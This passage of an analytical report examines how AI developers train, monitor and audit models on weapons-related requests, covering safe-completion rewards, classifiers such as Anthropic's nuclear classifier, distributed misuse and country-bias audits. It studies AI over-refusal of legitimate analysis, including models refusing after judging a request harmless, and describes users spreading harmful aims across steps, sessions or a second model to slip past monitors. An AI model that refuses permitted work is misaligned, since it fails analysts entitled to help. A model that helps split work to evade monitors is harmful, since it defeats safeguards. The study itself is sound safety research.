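In the case of the Corran's filmed failure, using invented scores, a full diagnosis with a repair might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An account of the usual causes and what they imply about the missile's readiness might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. The model therefore learns to give this partial answer. If the developer added the scores instead of multiplying them, the dangerous diagnosis would get almost the same reward as the flat refusal, 1.0 compared with 1.1.

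Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safe alternative. This trains the model to write something useful even when it has to withhold what the user asked for. After this training, GPT-5 declined to give figures for the pyrotechnic question, but it referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to write a checklist of questions for a supplier.

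A badly balanced reward can teach over-refusal directly. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a deliberately lopsided example. On risky requests, a refusal earns 3 points and an answer loses 3. On harmless ones, a refusal loses 1.5 and an answer earns 1.5. Suppose the model thinks a request is risky with probability *p*. Refusing then earns more on average when

3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) > −3*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*)

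which simplifies to *p* > 1/3. A model trained this way should refuse even when it thinks a request is probably harmless. Requests labelled ambiguous earn 2 points for a refusal and only 0.5 for an answer, so for these it always pays to refuse. A second version of the reward lowers the refusal score for ambiguous requests to −0.2, which removes that incentive. Weapons analysis contains many ambiguous requests, so this one setting could decide whether a model is of any use to analysts.

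### What safe-completion training achieved

OpenAI compared the two kinds of training in a controlled experiment, using two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5, which also differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic. Human reviewers, who weren't shown OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour.

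| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that humans judged safe, controlled experiment | 87% | 90% |
| Answer that humans judged more helpful, controlled experiment | 30% | 53% |
| Answers that humans judged safe, o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% |
| Answer that humans judged more helpful, o3 and GPT-5 | 32% | 56% |
| Unsafe biology answers with moderate or high harm, o3 and GPT-5 | 42.7% | 14.7% |

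The controlled results are the better evidence for the method. According to the automated grader, safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous requests and kept it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Answers also became more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the failures were probably less severe. On 620 biology requests, safety stayed level and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

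GPT-5 beat o3 by larger margins, including 9 percentage points on safety for ambiguous requests, but some of the difference may be because GPT-5 is a stronger model. OpenAI both trained the models and designed the tests, although the human reviewers came from outside the company. The results cover illicit behaviour broadly, and none is specific to conventional weapons, so they don't show that a model can tell rung 4 from rung 5.

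OpenAI has kept this approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completion as its main measure on difficult requests. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 at handling harmful requests safely and at helping with legitimate ones. OpenAI measured this without its external safeguards, so the gains come from the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An analyst flagged by mistake could therefore get more refusals than a colleague would.

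*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for exploring harmful ideas in its private reasoning, and separately for giving a safe final answer. The model learns to think a risky request through instead of stopping at the first sign of danger. The resulting model had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among open models of its class and size. Applied to weapons, though, the method could fill the private reasoning with the design work that the answer leaves out. That would be a serious drawback in an open-weight model, because users can read all of its reasoning.

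For harmless requests, *SAVeR²* (2026) rewards a model for recognising in its reasoning that the request is harmless, giving an answer that agrees with that reasoning, and being useful. It uses corresponding rewards for harmful requests. The agreement reward addresses a failure that would especially annoy weapons analysts, in which a model works out that a question is legitimate and then refuses anyway.

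### Models that learn words instead of the rule

A model can do well in training by learning which words tend to appear in forbidden requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured this in eight small open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They took harmful requests that the models had answered and added one unrelated word associated with harm. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also replaced a single word with a synonym in harmless requests that a model had refused, which cut refusals by 3 to 28 points.

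Very different harmful words shifted a model's internal state in much the same direction. When the researchers shifted it that way themselves, refusals rose even though the requests hadn't changed. In one model, weapons words such as "bomb" and "gun" ranked high among the words that caused this shift, though below slurs and sexual terms. An analyst can hardly avoid weapons words. Larger models may be less sensitive to single words, but this study doesn't test that.

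Removing words from a blocklist wouldn't solve the problem. In the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the models refused 30.5 per cent of requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 per cent of those without. But such terms and claims of authorisation together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a statistical summary of the whole request's meaning predicted them well. The models seem to have learned to refuse whatever resembles harmful material, and defensive work resembles it closely. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests to make a system more secure and none of those about reading logs. A model that treated weapons questions the same way would refuse to explain how a missile steers, because the explanation resembles help with steering one.

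### The same request in other words

Rewording an ambiguous request can also change how much a model discloses. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models five wordings of each such request. On average, all five answers were safe for 53 per cent of requests and all five were unsafe for 21 per cent. For the other 25 per cent, safety depended on the wording. The safest of the five answers hardly matters when a user is persistent, because that user can rephrase a refused question until the model answers.

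The researchers then showed each model the requests it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be right. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, so they had failed to identify the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer, even though they had originally given the unsafe detail. A clearer specification might help the first group, but the second can already identify the right kind of response and needs training to stay within the rule while writing.

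Physical harm and weapons were among the subjects on which models were most consistently safe. Hazardous substances, including poisons and biological agents, were among those on which they were least consistently safe, even though the rules should be strictest for biology. Models were also less consistent when asked to explain or troubleshoot than when asked for a plan or procedure. Rung 4 consists of explanation and troubleshooting, and rung 5 is largely troubleshooting.

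### Long tasks for agents

Judging a single answer is easier than judging a project that an agent works on for hours. *AgentDoG2* (2026) gives several reasons. Errors build up, the agent drifts from its original goal, and it makes worse use of early information as the record grows. It may also lose track of what it has already done. A user can exploit this by spreading a harmful aim over many steps that each look innocent.

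Tests show a modest decline in safety as conversations lengthen. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran 180 scenarios with an automated attacker, first with at most four turns and then with at most ten. The share of unsafe outcomes rose from 43.3 to 49.4 per cent, or 11 more scenarios. Part of the increase may reflect the attacker's extra attempts. The rise was largest, from 62.9 to 80 per cent, in scenarios testing whether the agent stayed stable over a long task.

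Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, found large differences between 13 models in conversations averaging about 15 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol had an unsafe completion rate of 2 per cent and an over-refusal rate of 7 per cent, while Mistral Large 3 had rates of 58 and 33 per cent. Fewer unsafe completions therefore need not mean more refusals of legitimate tasks. A model with poor judgement can evidently make both mistakes often, and better judgement can reduce both. The scenarios involved finance, software operations and office work, so they provide little direct evidence about weapons.

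Training on single answers may be part of the problem. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) argues that methods built for chat supervise the final response, whereas an agent does harm through the actions it takes along the way. Its method trains the agent to plan, check whether the next step is safe, and then act or refuse. A second model compares whole runs and rewards the better one. This halved one small model's score on harmful tasks and nearly doubled another's completion of harmless ones. OpenAI's newer tests likewise judge GPT-6 Astra's actions as well as its final message.

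A weapons rule for agents would have to apply to the accumulated work, because an agent that writes flight software one function at a time may never produce any single function that belongs on rung 6. Before writing each function, the agent would need to check what the finished program will do and whether the vehicle is a weapon.

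## Detecting design work hidden in ordinary requests

Even a well-trained model sometimes gives a forbidden answer, so companies also check conversations with separate systems. The best-documented check for weapons is a classifier for nuclear conversations. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, and announced it in 2025.

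### How the nuclear classifier came about

The NNSA knows which questions would help someone build a nuclear bomb, but much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic has its users' conversations but has to protect that data. They therefore needed a way to build and test a classifier without the NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic handing over user data.

NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They used what they learned to make a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic. Publishing the list would have been unwise because it would tell a bomb-builder which details matter.

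Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. To test it, they used examples from the NNSA to generate synthetic prompts, each labeled concerning or benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300, and a company spokesperson said that Anthropic used synthetic prompts instead of real conversations for privacy reasons. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. The company then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. Finally, it deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment.

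### What the test results imply

The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

These figures reveal the mix of prompts. Since there were no false alarms, every wrong label was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts, and 3.8 per cent of all its labels were wrong, so

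share of prompts that were concerning = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73 per cent

Of some 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and 80 benign. The classifier missed 11 or 12 of the concerning ones, or 5.2 per cent. Such misses are easy to confuse with false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2 per cent as benign conversations labelled harmful, and now carries a correction.

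The overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance on real traffic, where far fewer than 73 per cent of conversations are concerning. If one in 1,000 were, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

The more important figure for analysts and students is the false-alarm rate, and 80 benign prompts are too few to measure it well. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of getting no false alarms in 80 tries is

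(1 − *f*)⁸⁰

A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of benign prompts would still have a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80 in the test. That chance falls to 5 per cent only when the false-alarm rate reaches about 3.7 per cent, so by the usual statistical standard the test doesn't rule out rates up to that level. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 80 prompts are too few to support that. To rule out rates above 0.1 per cent, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

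The difference matters because benign conversations are much more common. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is concerning. This rate is an assumption, because Anthropic has said that nuclear conversations are rare but not how many are concerning. Then 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations would be concerning, and the classifier would catch about 95.

| False-alarm rate | Concerning conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
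|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | about 3,700 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At the highest rate, a reviewer would have to read about 40 flagged conversations to find one that was correctly flagged. That may be tolerable if a flag only leads to a further check. Such flags would be a poor basis for blocking answers automatically, because the company would interrupt about 3,700 legitimate conversations to stop 95.

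The detection rate may also be too high. Anthropic refined the classifier after each round of feedback, and a classifier usually does better on prompts its developers have already used to improve it. The company doesn't say whether its final figures came from new prompts.

### False flags during a news event

The classifier soon raised false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic had tested it on synthetic prompts to protect users' privacy. Those prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, which made the test easier than real traffic, where conversations often fell in between.

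These false flags fell on journalists and analysts, the people this kind of system most needs to avoid flagging. After a strike on a nuclear site, they ask how much enriched uranium a country has left and how soon it could build a bomb. Those are threat-assessment questions, but they share many words with questions that someone working on the bomb would ask.

Anthropic corrected the mistakes by adding a step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. This showed that the conversations were about the same current events. One conversation about enrichment can be hard to interpret, but the reason is easy to see when many similar ones suddenly appear just after a news report.

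Such a step can make a mediocre classifier useful. Suppose it clears nine in ten false flags (an invented figure) and keeps every correct one. At a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 2.5 to about 20 per cent. But Anthropic hasn't published how many flags the step cleared, or whether it wrongly cleared any. Reviewing conversations in groups could also let a serious request pass as a news question if it arrives during a wave of them.

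The company has little evidence that the classifier catches real misuse. Its own red-teamers, who didn't know about the classifier, sent deliberately concerning prompts during routine tests, and the classifier flagged them. This shows that it was working on live traffic, but prompts written to be concerning resemble the synthetic prompts, and a person who wants help with a bomb has reason to write less obviously.

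A classifier also can't detect misuse in traffic it doesn't screen. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons classifiers on exchanges with contractors for 11 months. The contractors probably posed less risk than anonymous users, but a detection rate measured on test prompts doesn't account for gaps of this kind. The nuclear classifier likewise covered only part of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it.

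### Why conventional weapons are harder

In September 2026 Anthropic announced new classifiers that detect and block requests related to high-yield explosives and weapons development. It has published no error rates for them. It also has not described a missile or drone equivalent of its work with the NNSA, which included a year of expert testing and an agreed list of indicators.

A list would be harder to write for these weapons. Few people have an innocent reason to ask about the inner workings of a nuclear warhead, but many need software that keeps an aircraft steady. In the navigation test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, models wrote code to fly a quadcopter between waypoints in gusty wind, and a company that delivers medicines by drone would need the same code. The easiest payload test involved dropping a weight on a still target, which is also how someone might deliver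 supplies to a flooded village.

A classifier for conventional weapons therefore has to rely more on evidence of what the vehicle is for. If the conversation mentions a warhead or includes a list of military targets or an instruction to detonate, the classifier can detect that evidence. If it covers only the flight controller, the classifier can flag a lot of civilian engineering or miss some weapons work, depending on where the company sets the threshold. Anthropic uses the classifiers anyway, arguing that a safeguard it can improve is better than none. That is reasonable if the company also measures how many rocket clubs, drone companies and analysts the classifiers block.

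Anthropic's published refusal rates don't show how often benign requests are refused in production. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 per cent of benign requests on sensitive subjects when it ran with the instructions used on the company's consumer site. This is a single overall rate for 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the model without the extra safeguards it runs in production, so the figure leaves out refusals that occur when a user's question trips a classifier.

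Screening for hidden weapons design would probably block some legitimate requests, as it has in cybersecurity, where companies have more experience with dual-use code. When Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back after the export order of June 2026, it used a stricter classifier, which it acknowledged flagged benign requests more often in routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1 it reduced the false alarms but deliberately kept a wide safety margin, so the classifiers still block some harmless work. A similar margin for weapons would affect professional flight software developers.

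*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for detecting hacking with a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each piece of text. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled segments of agents' work. With the threshold set to flag at most 5 per cent of benign work records, it detected 93.1 per cent of harmful segments. A monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7 per cent.

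This classifier reduced the system's output by only 0.6 per cent with 64 users at once, using one extra graphics processor, so a company could run something like it on all its traffic. Running a second large model over every step of an agent's work is often too slow and expensive.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would still be far too high for automatic blocking. If one work record in 1,000 were harmful, that rate would produce about 50 false flags for every correct one. The same approach might work less well for weapons, because it depends on a huge number of labelled examples. Nobody has described such a collection for missiles or drones, and people with the expertise to label one are scarcer than security engineers.

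### Work divided among sessions

Any system that judges one message at a time can miss a weapons project. Such a project consists of many small jobs, most of which look the same as civilian ones, and the evidence that connects them may be in another conversation, as it was in the Yemeni and Moscow procurement cases.

A calculation with invented figures shows what a longer view can add. Suppose that the odds are 1 to 1,000 that an account belongs to a weapons project, and that a certain kind of engineering request is three times as likely to come from such a project as from a civilian one. One request raises the odds to 3 to 1,000, or about 0.3 per cent, which wouldn't justify stopping anybody. If each further request counted as fresh evidence, seven of them would raise the odds to

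3⁷ ÷ 1,000 = 2,187 to 1,000

or about 69 per cent.

Civilian projects also send these requests together. Anyone building a delivery drone needs the autopilot, the camera software and the wind correction, so a seventh such request adds very little evidence to the first six. A reviewer learns much more from a detail that a civilian project would not contain. The Taiwanese targets in the Chinese air-defence suite were such a detail, but a check on an early version of the code would not have found them.

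The same problem arises when several accounts share the work. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor for hacking that groups earlier conversations by similarity and consults the most relevant groups when judging a new conversation. When benign conversations outnumbered attack conversations ten to one, it caught 81.1 to 87.2 per cent of attack campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.35 to 3.09 per cent of benign conversations, depending on its settings. An ordinary monitor caught 75 per cent and wrongly flagged 2.72 per cent. The grouped approach also stopped campaigns after fewer harmful steps, and most traffic went through about as quickly as before.

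So a longer memory caught roughly 6 to 12 more campaigns in every 100 for a similar number of false alarms. The gain is worthwhile but modest, and the study concludes that the method "does not solve" distributed misuse. Real traffic would also be harder than the test because benign conversations would outnumber attacks by far more than ten to one. That would multiply the false flags and make related conversations harder to find.

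A company that reviewed its own accounts perfectly would still miss work done elsewhere. In ten sessions with Claude Fable 5.1, outside testers tried to build hacking tools without revealing the goal to the model. Six sessions produced nothing that worked. The other four succeeded only because the testers also used a second, weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. If that model had belonged to another company, or had run on the testers' own computer, Anthropic would have had only the harmless-looking part of the work. Companies therefore have a practical reason to tell one another about the projects they find.

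Human investigators seem to have done much of the detection in those cases. Anthropic says it found all four weapons-development projects through internal investigations into suspected weapons development, but does not say what prompted them. It linked the air-defence researcher to Chinese institutions by combining account details with content that its safeguards had flagged. An automatic flag may therefore be most useful as a reason to investigate further, and the decision to ban a user can wait for the wider evidence.

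Account-level review can clear analysts as well as catch designers. Someone whose question about a failed launch looks suspicious may have a long record of comparing test notices, measuring photographs and drafting articles, with no flight logs or guidance code. But a system that simply added up suspicious topics would soon give a missile analyst, who asks about missiles every day, a higher score than a weapons team that never mentioned them. As with the compilation argument, the review has to be based on what all the answers together would let the user build.

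### The cost in privacy

A company can check a single message without storing it, but to review a whole account it has to keep conversations, sometimes for months, and read them together. Those conversations may include material unrelated to weapons, such as a journalist's notes on a confidential source, another business's unreleased designs or a user's medical questions.

Linking accounts extends the search to people who have done nothing suspicious. Anthropic had good reason to look at the Russian drone team's other accounts, but it had to examine them to learn that they contained only ordinary freelance work. A mistaken link would expose an unrelated customer to the same examination.

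The effort of reading used to limit this kind of scrutiny. In a separate test, the Frontier Red Team asked models to work out which accounts in collections of simulated social-media posts belonged to the same person. A typical collection ran to about 37,000 words, which would take a human analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. The team presented this as a danger, because much of people's protection from surveillance comes from the effort of searching through what they have written. An AI company's customers lose the same protection when the company can have a model read everything they type.

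Companies can limit how much a review intrudes on users. They could examine an account's history only after flagging a request for design support, and have software summarise the relevant conversations before any employee reads them. They could also delete data the review doesn't need, and require stronger evidence to link accounts than to examine one. A question about a missile's published range should not trigger a review. These limits would let some projects go unnoticed for longer, but a company can justify reviewing an account sooner when nuclear or biological weapons are involved.

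Mistakes at this level also harm users more than a blocked answer does. Anthropic lets banned users appeal, but it may restrict which of their data they can export, depending on the violation. It can also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity. Members whose accounts are in good standing then have to ask for a review, so a mistake about one researcher could interrupt the work of everyone at an institute.

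## Auditing whether the line is drawn correctly and evenly

When an assistant refuses an analyst's question, the analyst can't tell whether it would have answered the same question about another country's missile, or whether it gave a weapons builder more help the same day. An audit could find out, but it would have to measure how often the model gives design support, how often it refuses legitimate analysis, how much experts agree on borderline requests, and whether the model treats equivalent questions about different countries' weapons the same way.

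An auditor needs all four results because a model can do well on one by failing another. A model that refuses everything never helps a weapons builder and treats all countries alike, while one that answers everything never turns away an analyst.

### Tests that pair harmful and harmless prompts

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the data company Scale AI that measures both harmful help and over-refusal. Experienced testers wrote 500 public prompts designed to trick a model into helping with mass-casualty weapons and explosives, political violence or crime. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. For each harmful prompt, the testers also wrote four to seven yes/no questions about the model's answer, such as whether it names specific chemicals for making explosives. Three AI judges vote on each question, and the average share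 of "yes" verdicts is the model's risk score. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The AI judges agreed with human graders 89 per cent of the time.

The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*, includes these scores. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
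| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.61 | 2.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 13.43 | Not listed |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 14.24 | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 15.60 | Not listed |

Among the older models in the table, those with lower risk scores refused more harmless questions. The three current models all have low risk scores, and the gaps between them are small enough to be due to chance. But the leaderboard doesn't show whether they score low by refusing more harmless questions, because Scale AI last updated its over-refusal table in September 2025.

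The scoring rules also hide some over-refusal. If a provider's filter blocks a harmless prompt before the model can respond, Scale AI doesn't count it as a refusal, though a model gets a perfect score of 0 when the filter blocks a harmful one. Suppose a model refuses 5 of 500 harmless prompts and a filter blocks another 50. The over-refusal score would be about 1 per cent, although 11 per cent of the prompts would go unanswered. An audit of weapons questions has to count these blocks, since companies increasingly rely on separate classifiers.

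A low over-refusal score is also weak evidence of how a model handles weapons analysis. Only nine of the 500 public prompts fall under "illegal weapons", and none of the ten categories is about missiles or military drones. Many of the harmless counterparts to harmful prompts are far from borderline, such as one in the benchmark's successor that asks whether to clean a toilet with ammonia, bleach or both.

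Refusal rates depend heavily on which questions the testers choose. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 per cent of the questions that US Army veterans wrote for FitzGerald and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45.1 per cent. The veterans had picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures don't show how often either model refuses in general. Five closed models, including these two, together refused only 7.0 per cent of the harmless English prompts in the successor to FORTRESS.

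Even the ranking of models can change from one set of questions to another. DeepSeek R1 has a very low over-refusal score on FORTRESS, and it answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model. Yet when Johns and colleagues asked about military law and doctrine, R1 refused questions in nine categories, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 hardly refused any. An auditor who wants to know how a model responds to missile analysts therefore has to test it with the kinds of questions those analysts ask.

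### The Korean version

Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute built the successor, *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), to test whether safeguards work the same way in another language and setting. It uses 1,235 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Translators put the prompts into Korean and, where a prompt mentioned American places or institutions, also wrote versions with Korean equivalents. For example, they replaced Groom Lake, the American test site, with South Korea's Anheung test site.

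The closed models refused 7.0 per cent of the harmless prompts in English and 11.3 per cent of the same prompts in Korean. For prompts with a Korean setting, the rates were 10.9 per cent in English and 14.7 per cent in Korean. Each comparison uses the same questions in both languages, so the higher refusal rates in Korean are clearly an effect of language. The effect of setting is less clear because the 7.0 per cent figure also includes questions that mention no country.

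Compliance with harmful requests also varied by language. When the researchers asked directly, without the tricks, the closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English on average, while five open-weight models complied 6 points more often in Korean. A company that tested only in English would miss both effects.

One part of the benchmark works against open-source weapons analysis. It covers leaks of military information and is meant to elicit details such as the coordinates of bases, unit composition and deployment layouts. An answer is scored as harmful if it appears to release sensitive details, whether or not they are correct. That makes sense for a secret guard rota, but Lewis and Eveleth published the location of a missile field, and arms-control institutes routinely list which units have which missiles. Training a model to do well on this part could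 teach it to refuse to help with some of this work.

### What equal treatment means

Studies of country bias have looked more at what models say about countries than at whether they answer. An early study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models, all now old, on 400 foreign-policy scenarios, swapping the countries to make 66,473 questions. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

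In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) compared language models' answers with UN Security Council records. In one test, they asked four models to vote as each permanent member on 66 failed draft resolutions, then compared the answers with the real votes. Across their tests, the models tended to make China and Russia look more opposed than they were in the records, and Britain, France and the United States more supportive.

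Choi and colleagues argue that a model is unbiased about countries when it portrays each one accurately, even if that means portraying them differently. For weapons questions, this standard should apply to what the model says, but not to whether it answers. If one government has often exaggerated its missile tests and another hasn't, the model should be more sceptical of the first government's claims. It should still be equally willing to assess both, and hold both to the same standard of evidence.

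A model's willingness to answer can differ a great deal depending on the nationality in the prompt. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models matched prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. On a second set, about practical decisions such as housing help, it refused 58 North Korean prompts and 33 American ones. The other two models refused none.

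Many bias audits would have missed this because they discard refusals before scoring. When Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back, the usual scoring tools still didn't identify the problem, and several made the North Koreans look better treated, since a polite refusal contains no insult. Refusals are also easy to miscount. Llama refused 58 of the second set of North Korean prompts, but in 20 of those refusals it wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe. A search for the straight apostrophe would have found only 38, and the gap between the two countries would have almost disappeared.

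It is hard to predict which way an assistant will be biased. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some Chinese and Russian models refused most often when asked about political figures from their own country. Google's Gemini, with its safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. An American assistant could therefore be more cautious about North Korean missiles because they sound threatening, or about American ones because it treats them as sensitive.

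### A matched-request audit

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for an audit of weapons questions. The researchers wrote political requests in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. When the researchers asked in Chinese, these models shifted from refusing outright towards deflecting, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have underestimated the effect.

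*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) compared 5,600 pairs of legal questions in which two countries swapped roles as attacker and victim. All seven open-weight models tested treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than invented or uncontested ones, by 0.5 to 2.1 points on a 15-point scale. For some models, much of this gap came from refusing to answer, or rejecting the premise, for only one of the two countries. The invented countries serve as a control because a model's answers vary somewhat even when politics can't be the reason.

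An audit of the line between analysis and design could use the same method with three kinds of change.

| What changes | Example | Result if the line is right |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The same invented missile and figures, attributed to the United States, China, India or an invented state | Equal willingness and detail |
| Stated role | No role, student, journalist or missile engineer | No effect on range estimates, and no role unlocks guidance code |
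| Level of detail | A range estimate, the usual causes of a failure, then a repair based on flight data | The model withholds more as the answer does more of a builder's work |

The auditor hopes to find no difference in the first two rows but does hope to find one in the third, because a model that treated every level of detail alike would not be applying the request ladder.

Using an invented missile keeps the physics identical, but a model may reply that no such missile exists. The auditor should also test real missiles with similar amounts of public information, and report those results separately because the match is never exact. A user's stated role can also be a legitimate reason for a different response. OpenAI requires approval for national-security work, so if its model is more cautious with someone who claims to work for a defence ministry, the auditor should check the company's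 rules before calling that a mistake.

Weapons analysts would then grade the answers without seeing the country, the stated role or the model's name. They should record refusals, filter blocks, deflections and partial answers separately, and check whether the full answers are correct. Comparing refusal rates alone would miss the bias of a model that answered every question about Chinese missiles carefully and every question about American ones vaguely.

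### Whether experts agree

If graders disagree about a request, nobody can say which response was the mistake. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the Korean benchmark, two people gave the same verdict on 94 per cent of the yes/no questions about whether an answer contained a particular harmful detail. By chance, they would have given the same verdict on about 52 per cent, so kappa was 0.87. When two people had to sort the same kind of questions into seven types of harm, kappa was only 0.57. Liu and colleagues' human coders, who judged only how a model had responded, reached 0.89.

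People thus agree well on concrete questions and much less on abstract categories. Human graders shouldn't have to decide whether an answer about weapons "is design support". The concrete questions suggested for training rubrics, such as whether an answer includes code that a missile could run, would suit them better. Agreement will probably still be lowest on explanations of failed tests. The auditor should publish those cases as contested and leave them out of the error rate.

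Automated grading would be cheaper, but AI judges can also refuse to grade material. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge in the Korean benchmark, but it graded only 77 per cent of the material and declined the rest.

### How many requests an audit needs

Suppose a model refuses 20 per cent of questions about one country's missiles and 30 per cent about another's. By the usual standards, an audit should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If the two groups contain different questions, the number of requests in each is roughly

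7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates and 7.84 comes from the chosen standards. Here this gives 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290. Smaller gaps need many more requests.

| Refusal rates | Requests in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,310 |

Matched pairs reduce the number, because the auditor compares the model's two responses to the same question. The number of pairs is roughly

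7.84 × (*d* − *g*²) ÷ *g*²

where *g* is the gap and *d* is the share of pairs in which the model refuses one version and answers the other. If it refuses only the second country's version in 15 per cent of pairs and only the first's in 5 per cent, *d* is 0.20, *g* is 0.10, and about 150 pairs are enough. That is 300 requests in total instead of 580. The saving disappears if the model's two decisions are unrelated, since the formula then gives 290 pairs.

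Reworded versions of a question add less information than new questions, because the model tends to respond to them in similar ways. In the unpaired design, if an auditor wrote five versions of each question and the model's responses to them had a correlation of 0.5, each group would need three times as many requests, or 870. An auditor also has to choose the main comparison in advance, because testing ten pairs of countries gives a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" gap by luck, if the tests are independent.

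Failing to find a gap doesn't prove equal treatment, especially in a small audit. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by testing whether two rates were within 10 percentage points of each other. If both groups have a refusal rate of 20 per cent, an audit would need about 270 requests per group to show this with 80 per cent power.

These numbers are manageable. If three analysts each spent ten minutes on every answer from 150 pairs, they would need a total of about 150 hours for one comparison on one model. Measuring a refusal rate near 1 per cent would take far longer, so automated graders would have to do the first pass.

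### Who could carry it out

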